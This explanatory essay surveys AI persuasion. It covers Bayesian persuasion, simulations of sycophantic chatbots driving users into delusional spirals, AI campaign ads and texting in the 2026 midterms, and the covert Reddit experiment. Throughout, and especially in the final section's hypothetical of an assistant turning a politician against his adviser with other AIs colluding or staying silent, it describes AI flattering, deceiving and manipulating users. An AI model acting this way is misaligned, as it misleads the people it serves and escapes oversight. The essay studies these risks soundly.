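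### The prosecutor and the judge

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) asks whether a persuader can benefit even when the listener assesses him correctly. In its example, a judge thinks a defendant is 30% likely to be guilty and will convict if that probability reaches 50%. A prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor chooses which tests to run and which witnesses to question, but he must report the full results honestly, and the judge knows what he chose.

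If he investigates nothing, the judge always acquits. If his investigation reveals the whole truth, she convicts 30% of the time. His best choice is an investigation that always reports "guilty" for a guilty defendant, but also reports "guilty" for an innocent one with probability 3/7. Out of 100 defendants, the results would be:

| | Reported guilty | Reported innocent |
|---|---|---|
| 30 guilty defendants | 30 | 0 |
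| 70 innocent defendants | 30 | 40 |

The judge starts with 3-to-7 odds that a defendant is guilty. A "guilty" report is 7/3 times as likely for a guilty defendant as for an innocent one (1 ÷ 3/7), so the odds become even and she convicts. She convicts 60 of the 100 defendants, although she knows that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

Her beliefs are still right on average. She is 50% sure of guilt in 60 cases and certain of innocence in the other 40, which averages to 30%, the share of defendants who are actually guilty. Half of the people she convicts are guilty, just as she thinks. Her verdicts are correct in 70 cases out of 100, the same number as if she had acquitted everyone. The investigation has therefore left her accuracy unchanged, and only the prosecutor has benefited from it.

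The prosecutor steers the judge without deceiving her or bypassing her reasoning, so it is doubtful whether this counts as manipulation. But anyone who counted only the judge's verdicts would see the prosecutor raise the conviction rate from 0% to 60%.

The prosecutor's success depends on how sure the judge needs to be. He can get at most a share of defendants convicted equal to her initial probability of guilt divided by the probability at which she convicts, here 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 60%. If she convicted only at 99%, he could get about 303 convictions per 1,000 defendants, and only about 3 of those convicted would be innocent. A rational listener who demands strong evidence before acting is therefore hard to exploit in this way, but someone deciding whether to click a link may act on much weaker evidence.

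The example also assumes that the prosecutor commits to an investigation and reports whatever it finds. Kamenica (2019), in *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, defends this assumption for courts on the grounds that American law requires prosecutors to disclose evidence that favours the accused. The assumption also fits a school that publishes its grading policy, since employers know how the school turns ability into grades. A chatbot's developers also settle much of its behaviour before a conversation starts, but its users can't inspect the policy it follows.

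### Misleading people with true statements

A persuader who can hide evidence has more power, even if he never lies. The essay *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her* illustrates this with a coin that lands on one side two-thirds of the time. The favoured side is equally likely to be heads or tails. Someone flips the coin ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads.

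If the reporter would have mentioned those three flips whatever their results, each head doubles the odds that the coin favours heads, bringing them to 8 to 1, a probability of 89%. But if the reporter mentions every head and no tails, the other seven flips must have been tails, and the odds are 1 to 16, or about 6%. The same true sentence supports opposite conclusions depending on the reporter's rule, so a listener who mistakes the rule will confidently draw the wrong one.

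Selective reporting does not fool a Bayesian who knows the rule for choosing what to report. In some markets, if buyers know that a seller has test results and can't falsify them, they can assume that any result he withholds is bad, which gives him a reason to reveal all but the worst. Most chatbot users can't draw such conclusions from what a chatbot leaves out, because they don't know which facts it could have mentioned.

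*How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018) models how a propagandist can influence policymakers' beliefs about science. It concludes that sharing only the convenient results is less risky than outright fraud, and often more effective. Journalists who try to be fair to both sides of a scientific controversy can unintentionally have much the same effect as the propagandist.

It would be a mistake, though, to reject every argument that was selected to support one side. *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, from Read the Sequences, warns that people can use selection as an excuse to dismiss whatever they dislike. If someone already knows the best arguments for her own side, an opponent's one-sided case gives her no reason to think she has missed other good ones. She is most at risk of being misled when a subject is new to her and she hears only one side of it.

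### A chatbot that agrees with its user

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) applied this kind of reasoning to long chatbot conversations. The simulated user wants to know whether a claim, such as "vaccines are safe", is true. In the simulations the claim is true, but she starts out giving it a 50% chance of being true.

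In each round, the user first states an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her beliefs. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are safe, she says they are safe 70% of the time and dangerous the other 30%. The bot then privately draws two facts, each with a 3/5 chance of supporting the truth and a 2/5 chance of supporting the falsehood. It reports one of them to the user, who updates her belief by Bayes' rule.

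An impartial bot picks one of its two facts at random and reports it truthfully. A sycophantic bot reports whatever best supports the opinion the user has just stated, making it up if necessary. Chandra and colleagues varied the share of sycophantic replies from 0% to 100%. The bot never tries to convince the user of anything in particular, and it isn't told whether the claim is true.

The user in the basic version is naive, meaning she assumes every reply is impartial. A reply that supports the falsehood therefore multiplies its odds by 3/5 ÷ 2/5 = 1.5, and a reply that supports the truth divides them by 1.5. Chandra and colleagues call a spiral "catastrophic" if the user becomes at least 99% sure of the falsehood within 100 rounds. She reaches that level after twelve more replies for the falsehood than against it, when the odds are 1.5¹², or about 130 to 1 (99.2%). Eleven would leave them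 at about 86 to 1, just under 99%. The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations at each level of sycophancy.

With an impartial bot, users hardly ever became sure of the falsehood. Even in an endless conversation, the chance of a long enough run of misleading facts is (2/3)¹², or about 0.8%. When every reply was sycophantic, half of the users became sure of the falsehood. Such a bot gives the user no information about the world, so the outcome depends on which opinions the user happens to voice early on.

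Chandra and colleagues then tested a bot that could report only true facts but picked the one that best suited the user. It caused fewer spirals than the bot that could invent facts. But for both bots, making just 10% of replies sycophantic raised the rate of spirals significantly above that of an impartial bot.

One can also calculate from the model's rules how many naive users would ever become 99% sure of the falsehood if the conversation had no time limit.

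| Sycophantic replies | Bot that can invent facts | Bot that only selects true facts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Half | 31% | 6% |
| All | 50% | 15% |

Within 100 rounds most of these rates would be somewhat lower, especially the 6%, because that bot misleads people slowly.

The truthful bot can mislead a user because it chooses which of two facts to tell her. Once she is nearly sure of the falsehood, she voices it almost every time, and the bot picks a fact that supports it whenever it has one. Only 40% of all facts support the falsehood, but the chance that at least one of two does is 1 − (3/5)² = 64%, so 64% of the facts she hears support it.

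If a rational user is already nearly sure of the falsehood, whether she can recover by continuing to talk depends on how often the bot is sycophantic. Misleading messages outnumber accurate ones if more than one in six of an inventing bot's replies are sycophantic, or more than five in twelve of a truthful bot's. Further conversation would then make her surer, instead of bringing the quick recovery that some people expect of healthy adults. At lower rates of sycophancy, it would tend to correct her.

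Real chatbots may be above or below these levels. Chandra and colleagues cite a sycophancy rate of roughly 50–70%, measured by Fanous and colleagues. But *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) reports that, in the same research, chatbots changed a correct answer to an incorrect one in only 14.7% of cases. Neither figure exactly measures sycophancy as defined in the model.

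A bot's invented facts do less harm when they don't depend on the user's opinion. Chandra and colleagues also simulated a bot that made random claims as often as the sycophantic bot flattered. It misled some naive users, but significantly fewer than the sycophantic bot did. Random claims support each side equally often, so they dilute the evidence without reversing it.

### A test with number sequences

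Batista and Griffiths analysed a similar situation and then tested it on people. In their model, a user tells a chatbot her theory, and the chatbot replies with examples that would be likely if the theory were true. She mistakes them for a fair sample of the world. Batista and Griffiths showed that each user grows more confident in her theory, even though the theories, averaged over many users, come no closer to the truth.

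The researchers asked 557 adults to discover the rule behind sequences of three numbers, starting with 2-4-6. The rule was that all the numbers must be even. Many people are tempted by a narrower rule, such as "numbers that increase by two", which 8-10-12 seems to confirm. In each of three rounds, participants stated a theory and rated their confidence in it. Between rounds, an AI system gave them a new sequence, and the researchers varied how it chose the sequences.

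| How the AI chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| To fit the participant's theory | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Ordinary GPT-5.1, no instructions on choosing | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| To contradict the participant's theory | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| At random from even-number sequences | 29.5% | −56.8 |

The sequences chosen to fit or contradict a person's theory were also supposed to follow the true rule, so those versions of the AI could mislead people without lying. People who used the ordinary chatbot, which wasn't instructed to flatter anyone, did about as badly as those whose AI was instructed to confirm their theories.

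The results show that the participants responded to biased samples as the model predicted, not that they reasoned perfectly. More people dropped out of the random group than out of the other groups, which may have affected its results. The task took about five minutes, and nobody had a stake in the answer. Someone with a stake in whether a theory is true might look harder for exceptions or be more reluctant to find them.

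### How ideal the naive user is

The naive user reasons correctly from the false assumption that the bot is always impartial, so her failure is weaker evidence against rationality than the paper's title implies.

Her assumption is also unusually rigid, because she gives no weight to the possibility that the bot is sycophantic. Nothing it does can make her suspect it. It could agree with her 100 times in a row, even after she changed her mind, and she would still treat each reply as impartial. An ideal reasoner would keep some doubt about a source she had just met.

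But the naive user is still relevant to healthy adults, because a person can be psychologically healthy without knowing how a chatbot picks its answers. A sensible person who has never heard of sycophancy might assume a chatbot works like an encyclopedia. Vigilance towards the source would help her only if she knew there was something to look for.

### Warnings in the model

A user who knows how the bot works is a harder case for the resistance assumption. Chandra and colleagues gave such a user full knowledge of the bot's methods, including its ability to invent facts. She doesn't know how often the bot uses these methods, and starts by treating every level of sycophancy as equally likely. In each round, she revises her beliefs about both the claim and the bot.

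The warning helped a lot. No more than about 1.5% of warned users became sure of the falsehood at any level of sycophancy. But when 10–50% of an inventing bot's replies were sycophantic, the rate was still significantly higher than with an impartial bot. The rate fell above that range because the bot agreed so often that users could tell it was sycophantic.

The truthful bot misled warned users more often than the inventing bot did. Chandra and colleagues think this is because selecting true facts leaves fewer signs of sycophancy for users to detect. A truthful bot sometimes has no fact that supports the user's view, so it occasionally has to disagree with her, as an impartial bot would. Whenever at least 20% of its replies were sycophantic, the truthful bot also misled warned users significantly more often than an impartial bot did.

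The low rates follow partly from probability theory. When a listener with an accurate picture of her source is 99% sure of something, she is right at least 99 times for every time she is wrong. If a claim is initially as likely to be true as false, she can therefore become 99% sure of it in at most 1 in 99 of the cases where it is false.

This limit applies to the warned user on average across all the levels of sycophancy she considers possible, though some individual levels can exceed it. No strategy can exceed the average limit as long as she understands the bot correctly. Chandra and colleagues compare her to Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge, and the comparison is fair in that knowing a persuader's strategy doesn't make either of them immune. But the prosecutor gets twice as many convictions as the full truth would produce because the judge convicts when she is 50% sure of guilt. If the judge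 needed to be 99% sure, as the warned user does, the prosecutor would gain almost nothing.

If a bot is highly sycophantic, the warned user learns to discount what it tells her. Her belief stays near 50%, so she avoids the falsehood but doesn't learn the truth.

Real warnings are likely to work less well than this. A label saying that a chatbot may be too agreeable would not explain how the chatbot chooses what to say, and few people could do the calculation if it did. Chandra and colleagues also cite experiments in which some users became more sceptical after detecting sycophancy, while others accepted it, including one who said the chatbot was "manipulating you, just not in a bad way". Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks both suspected their chatbots but kept talking to them.

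### What the model leaves out

The simulated user has no friends, newspapers or second chatbot. Suppose she also heard impartial facts from an outside source. Each would support the truth 60% of the time and the falsehood 40%, so on average it would move her toward the truth by the equivalent of 0.2 facts. When she is nearly sure of the falsehood, each message from a bot that always selects the most agreeable true fact moves her 0.28 the other way. To start recovering, she would need to hear at least three impartial facts for every two messages from that bot, or more than five for every message from a bot that always invents facts.

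Someone who asks a chatbot a few questions a week would easily get that many facts elsewhere, but someone who talks to one for sixteen hours a day probably wouldn't. The sources also have to be independent of the chatbot. Kamenica notes that people defend a free press and courts that hear both sides partly because they believe competing sources reveal more information, and that several economic models support this belief.

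The simulated user also can't end the conversation. One message raises her confidence only from 50% to 60%, and she needs at least twelve rounds to reach 99%. Every reply gives her a new, independent fact, but a real chatbot may repeat the same point in different words, and a careful listener would count that point only once.

A starting belief of 50% fits an open question better than it fits the idea that the universe is false. If the user began by giving the falsehood a chance of one in a million, she would need 46 net confirmations instead of 12, and at first she would almost never voice the false opinion, leaving the bot little to agree with. Chandra and colleagues report that a lower initial belief in the falsehood makes spirals less frequent but doesn't change the pattern. The model doesn't explain how anyone comes to take an outlandish idea seriously.

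Other omissions make the model's bot less dangerous than a real one. It can't make anyone feel special. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, 37.5% of the chatbots' messages ascribed grand significance to the user, and the chatbots sometimes dismissed evidence against the user's beliefs. The simulated user also never gets tired or wants a claim to be true.

Chandra and colleagues describe their ideal user as an upper limit on how well humans can resist a sycophantic chatbot. That would be right if people had to listen to the same messages, had no other information, and tried to learn as much as possible from what they heard. But an ordinary person can ignore the chatbot or phone a friend.

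The model therefore refutes the idea that good reasoning alone makes someone immune. But Chandra and colleagues chose the model's numbers to be plausible rather than measuring them, so its rates can't be used to estimate how many chatbot users are at risk of becoming deluded.

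## Persuasion by AI outside the laboratory, and how far it could go

By November 2026, any campaign could rent the kind of AI system that had been more persuasive than champion debaters in experiments using typed conversations. If voters are as easy to persuade as the participants in those experiments, there should be signs of it in elections. Tadepalli looked for such signs in elections, foreign propaganda and social media, and found almost none.

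### Advertisements in the 2026 midterms

Tadepalli reports that campaigns in the American midterm elections spent at least $187 million on advertisements made with AI, and that Republicans, who did about 90% of this spending, lost heavily. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, also judges that the advertisements failed, though Republican strategists said campaigns were still learning how to use AI. James Talarico, a Democrat who was among the candidates most often shown in deepfakes (fabricated videos of real people), won the Senate race in Texas.

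The figures are mostly accurate. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) gives the same total, more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure. But its 90% is the Republican-affiliated share of the advertisements, not of the spending.

The total is probably too low. The Wesleyan Media Project finds AI advertisements by following news reports, searching for disclaimers and looking for AI visuals (*Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026). This method misses any advertisement whose AI content nobody noticed, which could include the most deceptive ones.

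Whatever the true figure, the known AI advertisements made up less than 3% of total advertising spending, which had passed $7 billion by late October, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026). If each dollar spent on them bought twice as much persuasion as a dollar spent on ordinary advertising, the extra effect would equal that of raising all advertising by less than 3%, which nobody could detect in the election results.

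The campaigns used AI to produce pictures and voices for advertisements, whereas the systems in the experiments answered each person's objections with dozens of claims. Some campaigns also used AI in less visible ways. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) describes Republicans testing advertisements on simulated voters, so AI may have helped shape even advertisements that contain no AI-generated material.

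Talarico's side also made an issue of the technology. *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire* (Shuham, 2026) describes an advertisement in which he walked past television sets showing the attacks on him and accused his opponent of using AI to lie. Another of his advertisements included the line "Made by humans, not AI." FiftyPlusOne reports that research by a foundation linked to political consultants suggests AI advertisements may backfire. If they did, some voters may have been reacting to the use of AI without weighing the claims.

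The philosopher Cailin O'Connor says in Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) that viewers who know a video is synthetic may still feel worse about the person in it.

Tadepalli finds the polls the most compelling evidence. If AI messages had won many voters over to the Republicans late in the campaign, the polls would have missed part of the swing, and Republicans should have beaten their polls. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This counts against a very large late effect. If AI had moved voters five points towards the Republicans after the last polls, something else would have had to produce a nine-point error in the other direction. But the argument can't rule out an effect of half a point, or any effect early enough for the polls to include it.

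### Chatbots that text voters

Chatbots that exchange text messages with voters are closer to what researchers tested. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that campaigns give a language model approved material and instructions for engaging voters. The model can hold thousands of conversations a day, recording what people care about and sometimes trying to change their minds.

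Tadepalli cites a campaign whose chatbot got replies from only 1.7% of the voters it targeted, though between 10% and 20% of those who replied kept talking for an hour or more. Other senders have published their own rates. Defend Our Courts, a group that used a chatbot to support Chris Taylor in Wisconsin's 2026 Supreme Court election, told Wisconsin Public Radio how many people had answered. WNYC's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* quotes a partner at Vector Political, a firm that specialises in AI texting. CMOtech reports figures from two companies that sell campaign software.

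| Sender | Number contacted | Reply rate |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign cited by Tadepalli | not given | 1.7% |
| Defend Our Courts, Wisconsin | over 1.1 million people | about 0.9% |
| Vector Political | not given | 5–10% |
| aKillion and Subtext, campaign focused on Washington | nearly 71,000 texts | 2% |

Vector's rate looks high compared with its other figures. The firm sent 2.5 million texts and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or roughly one for every hundred texts. That ratio and Vector's rate can both be right only if the typical person received several messages.

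The two software companies also claim a peak reply rate of 4.77%, which they call nearly five times the industry standard. That puts the standard at about 1%, so a 1.7% reply rate is fairly good for a political text. The small number of replies shows that people ignore campaign texts in general, not that they resist AI.

A very persuasive chatbot can appear ineffective if few people reply to it. If it won over one in ten of those who replied, which would be an extraordinary result for a canvasser, a reply rate of 1.7% would mean it persuaded only about one in 590 of the voters it targeted. That is hardly better than ordinary campaign contact, which persuades one in 800 shortly before a general election.

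Election results are even weaker evidence of whether a candidate's chatbot persuades voters. The Social Science Research Council notes that three presidential candidates offered voters chatbot versions of themselves before the 2024 election and that none succeeded. But candidates with poor prospects have more reason to try something new. Ace Parsi, the Democrat whose chatbot CBS News describes, was running in heavily Republican West Virginia. Taylor won easily in Wisconsin, but neither her win nor a loss by Parsi would be good evidence of what their chatbots contributed.

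### Influence operations

Governments that run covert propaganda have fewer scruples than most campaigns. Since 2024, OpenAI has reported on operations that used ChatGPT, from countries such as Russia, China and Iran. According to Tadepalli, none of the five operations in OpenAI's first report scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, a six-point measure of how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. Some used ChatGPT to reply to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

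These operations failed to find an audience, so they don't show whether an audience would have believed them. They also used the models of 2024, which were weaker than those that later beat the debaters. OpenAI can report only the operations it detects on its own service, so its reports would miss a government that ran a freely available model on its own computers. The most skilful operations are also probably the hardest to find.

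Tadepalli also mentions that the Midas Project uncovered hundreds of fake accounts that argued for letting the chip company Nvidia sell to China. Tadepalli doubts that the accounts changed anyone's mind, which is plausible, but nobody measured their effect.

### Attention and its price

Tadepalli thinks experiments make persuasion unusually easy because participants agree to pay attention and treat the AI as trustworthy by default. They may also hold their beliefs less firmly than people who would refuse to take part. Simon (2026), who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, makes a similar case in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*. Simon calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and says it is harder to get someone's attention in the first place.

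The cost of persuasion fits this view. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter costs between $48 and $75 with a language model, compared with $100 by traditional methods. A campaign with $1 million could therefore persuade about 13,000 to 21,000 people with AI and 10,000 without it, which is a useful but not overwhelming advantage. Most of the estimated cost is probably for reaching people, because generating a conversation costs very little. Cheaper or better models would then do little to reduce the total unless they also needed fewer contacts for each person persuaded.

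Both prices look too low for a general election. If contact persuades one voter in 800, a campaign that pays $100 per persuaded voter can spend only 12.5 cents on each person it contacts, which is not enough to send a canvasser to a door. The estimates may apply to easier contests, or they may include changes in survey answers that would never become votes.

### Whether ignoring a message is resistance

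A person who deletes a campaign text hasn't been manipulated, but only because she never encountered the argument, so deleting the text doesn't show that she could resist it. If 98.3% of voters don't reply to such texts, the campaign learns that they are hard to reach, but not how they would respond to an hour's conversation.

Still, ignoring a message can involve judgment. Someone who deletes a text because it comes from a campaign has assessed the source and decided that it isn't worth her time. This is the epistemic vigilance Sperber and Mercier describe, and it takes little effort and is often sensible. But filtering by sender rather than content blocks useful information along with lies. It also depends on knowing what the sender wants. Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent* reports that one supplier encourages campaigns to disclose that an AI is writing,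 but a dishonest sender would not disclose it.

The few people who do reply may also differ from everyone else. Vector Political says that some voters talk to its chatbot for hours. These voters may be interested in politics, lonely or bored, but no published figures show which. If lonely people reply more often, a vulnerable minority would bear more of the risk from unsolicited messages, even if lonely people were no easier to persuade once a conversation began.

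This protection disappears when people start the conversation themselves, because no one has to win their attention. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reports that millions of Americans turned to chatbots for election information, and that some chatbots recommended candidates. It cites a Pew Research Center survey in which about half of American adults used chatbots and 42% of those users searched for information with them. That is about one adult in five, or roughly twelve times the share of voters who answered the campaign's chatbot, though not all of them were asking about politics.

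Someone who asks a chatbot how to vote also has little reason to think it has an aim of its own, and usually it doesn't. But in the experiments on hidden aims, few people noticed the aim. A company that wanted to influence voters through its own popular assistant would already have their attention, which campaigns struggle to buy. The midterms therefore give little reassurance about what such a company could do.

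### The covert experiment on Reddit

One experiment outside the laboratory did produce a strong effect. Researchers at the University of Zurich used GPT-4o to write comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite strangers to argue against it. The other users didn't know they were talking to an AI or taking part in a study. According to Linch, the AI's accounts ranked in the 98th percentile of users for changing people's minds.

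The AI posed at different times as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, and a black man opposed to the Black Lives Matter movement. Such identities make an argument hard to question, because readers tend to defer to someone who has lived through what they are discussing. They also prevent readers from accurately judging the source.

The ethical objections are serious. The users had not consented to the experiment and could not withdraw because they did not know about it. People who had really been abused may have confided in, or taken comfort from, a fictitious fellow victim. The researchers abandoned the study after a public backlash.

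Linch agrees that the forum experiment was unethical, but argues that this makes it more realistic, since people who use AI to manipulate others will not ask for consent or forbid lying. A test by OpenAI partly supports this. Paid raters judged written arguments like those on the forum, and GPT-4o scored at about the 78th percentile. If scores follow a bell curve, that is about 1.3 standard deviations below the 98th percentile reached on the forum. The lies may explain some of that gap, but so may the fact that the raters were scoring arguments, while forum users were deciding whether an argument had changed their minds.

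About one user in fifty did at least as well as the AI, so its rank at the 98th percentile is also not superhuman. People who post on r/ChangeMyView ask strangers to challenge their views, so the AI did not have to compete for their attention. The experiment shows that AI persuasion can work in public on a willing audience. It doesn't show how such persuasion would work on people who had not asked for an argument, and the AI's ranking doesn't indicate whether the people it persuaded were unusually vulnerable.

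### Four levels of persuasive ability

So AI is very persuasive once someone is listening, and unremarkable at getting people to listen. How good that makes it overall depends on what counts as persuasion. Linch counts every kind of directed influence, including deception, winning attention, building relationships and starting movements, and then sets out four rough levels:

- the median human
- the median professional at their own task, such as a salesperson making sales
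- the human peak, such as Zhou Enlai at diplomacy or Bill Clinton in face-to-face political discussion
- superhuman, meaning clearly better than the peak in several important respects

In October 2026, Linch judged that AI's persuasive ability was between that of the median human and the median professional. The experiments suggest a higher level, but Linch gave more weight to how little AI persuasion had changed outside them. In December, Linch kept that judgment for the real world but placed AI between the professional level and the human peak in laboratory settings (*Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, 2026).

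Linch also points out that industries that depend on persuasion have adopted language models about as fast as other office work has, and much more slowly than software engineering. If AI could outsell a good salesperson, firms would have a strong reason to use it. This is fair evidence, because sales are easy to count and the rewards are large. But adoption also depends on law, customers' dislike of machines and how quickly managers reorganise their staff, so it could plausibly lag a year or two behind ability.

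Linch thinks most researchers in the field would rate AI higher because they give more weight to the experiments. Much of this disagreement is about definitions, since the experiments test only a few of the abilities Linch counts.

### Whether AI could pass the human peak

Linch expects AI to be able to persuade much better than the best humans, and thinks this is reasonably likely to happen in the near future. This is plausible partly because the best human persuaders work under limits that don't apply to software. A great diplomat can hold only one conversation at a time and rarely learns exactly why an approach failed. A company with millions of users could train a model directly on whether people bought the product, changed their answer or came back the next day. In the UK experiments, even modest training of this kind made a small model clearly more persuasive.

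Sceptics reply that nobody has ever had the persuasive power that people fear in AI. Ambitious people have had thousands of years and strong incentives to find words that would make any stranger obey, and none has succeeded. Even the Unification Church's recruiters and the Chinese captors of Korean War prisoners failed to convert most of the people they worked on.

Subjects' willingness can explain most of what hypnosis achieves, even though hypnosis seems to be an exception. A stage hypnotist picks volunteers who want to join in. In the 1960s, the psychologists Martin Orne and Frederick Evans got hypnotised people to reach for a venomous snake and to throw what they believed was acid at an assistant. People the researchers had told to fake hypnosis did the same things. They said afterwards that they had trusted the experimenters to keep everyone safe.

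This undermines the idea that hypnosis overrides the will. But it gives little support to the view that healthy adults resist manipulation, because people in an ordinary state of mind did something apparently dangerous for a stranger they trusted.

The sceptical argument is strongest against instant conversion. Elon Musk predicted in an October 2026 post, which Tadepalli reproduces, that superintelligent persuaders would "one-shot" many people, perhaps including himself. No human has ever done this reliably, and no experiment suggests that an AI can. Linch's claim does not require instant conversion. It sets aside "hypnosis machines" and inputs that hijack the mind as a hacker hijacks a program, and Linch gives Muhammad's founding of a religion as one example of the peak of human persuasion. People like Muhammad changed what millions believed, but over many years and with help from followers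 and institutions.

The experiments don't suggest a sudden leap in persuasiveness either. If the trend in the UK study of 19 models continued, a thousandfold increase in the computing power used for the original training would add only about 5 points to a model's effect. But the trend comes from single conversations about policy and might not apply to a system that builds a relationship over months. Linch now thinks it somewhat less likely that superhuman persuasion will arrive before fully automated AI research. If automation greatly speeds up AI research, past trends may be a poor guide to progress in either persuasion or AI research.

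### Possible ceilings and ways past them

Attention, prior beliefs and rival persuaders could each limit how much even a very capable AI changes people's minds. The essay *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that a trusted assistant could overcome all three limits. It says people should picture an adviser who is nearly always right, rather than the salesman they tend to imagine.

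Its example is a busy politician whose AI tries to turn him against a longtime human adviser. The AI has earned his trust. He once dismissed its warning about an infrastructure bill, and his state then had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. Over a month, the AI raises doubts about the adviser. The politician's chief of staff, who also uses AI, has noticed the adviser's absences. A think-tank report shows that the adviser's past suggestions were poor, and constituents write to demand the opposite of what the adviser recommends. When the politician asks for arguments in the adviser's defence, the AI gives him the weakest it can find.

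The politician consults the AI all day, so getting attention is not an obstacle. Prior beliefs offer less protection than usual, because the claim is surprising but not absurd. The essay argues that an AI probably couldn't convince anyone that 1 + 1 = 3, and probably wouldn't need to. This fits the evidence that people are easier to persuade on unfamiliar subjects. An AI that can choose which falsehoods to promote could pick ones on which its user has no settled opinion.

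Control of information also weakens the check that rival sources provide. If six independent sources each gave the politician a report that was twice as likely if the adviser were disloyal as if he were loyal, the politician should multiply the odds of disloyalty by 2⁶, or 64. If all six were repeating the same AI, he should only double the odds. But he can't see that his sources share an origin, so he may reason well and still become almost certain of a lie.

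Each step in this story is plausible, and the experiment with misleading advisers supports one of them, since students often followed an adviser with a proven record even when the advice was false. But the essay deliberately assumes the worst case, in which the AI is determined to deceive, other AIs help it or stay silent, and nobody has taken precautions. The story also requires the AI to deceive several people consistently for weeks without any of them comparing what they've been told.

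Rival AIs seem the most promising of the three limits, and one helped Allan Brooks stop believing in his imaginary discovery. The essay recommends placing AIs with conflicting goals where they can catch each other's lies, and avoiding large memory banks that would let copies of one AI coordinate across a government. But it warns that a user who sees two trusted AIs disagree may side with a favourite or dismiss the disagreement as a glitch. A rival can also go along with the same story, as Gemini did when journalists gave it part of Brooks's conversation.

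Long relationships are the least tested part of the argument. Researchers have measured attachment to an AI over a month, but nobody has measured how much an assistant could change the beliefs of people who have trusted it for a year. Checking such an assistant for lies also takes a lot of work, because most of what it says will be true. If one claim in a thousand were a lie, someone who checked ten random claims a week would take about two years, on average, to find a lie.
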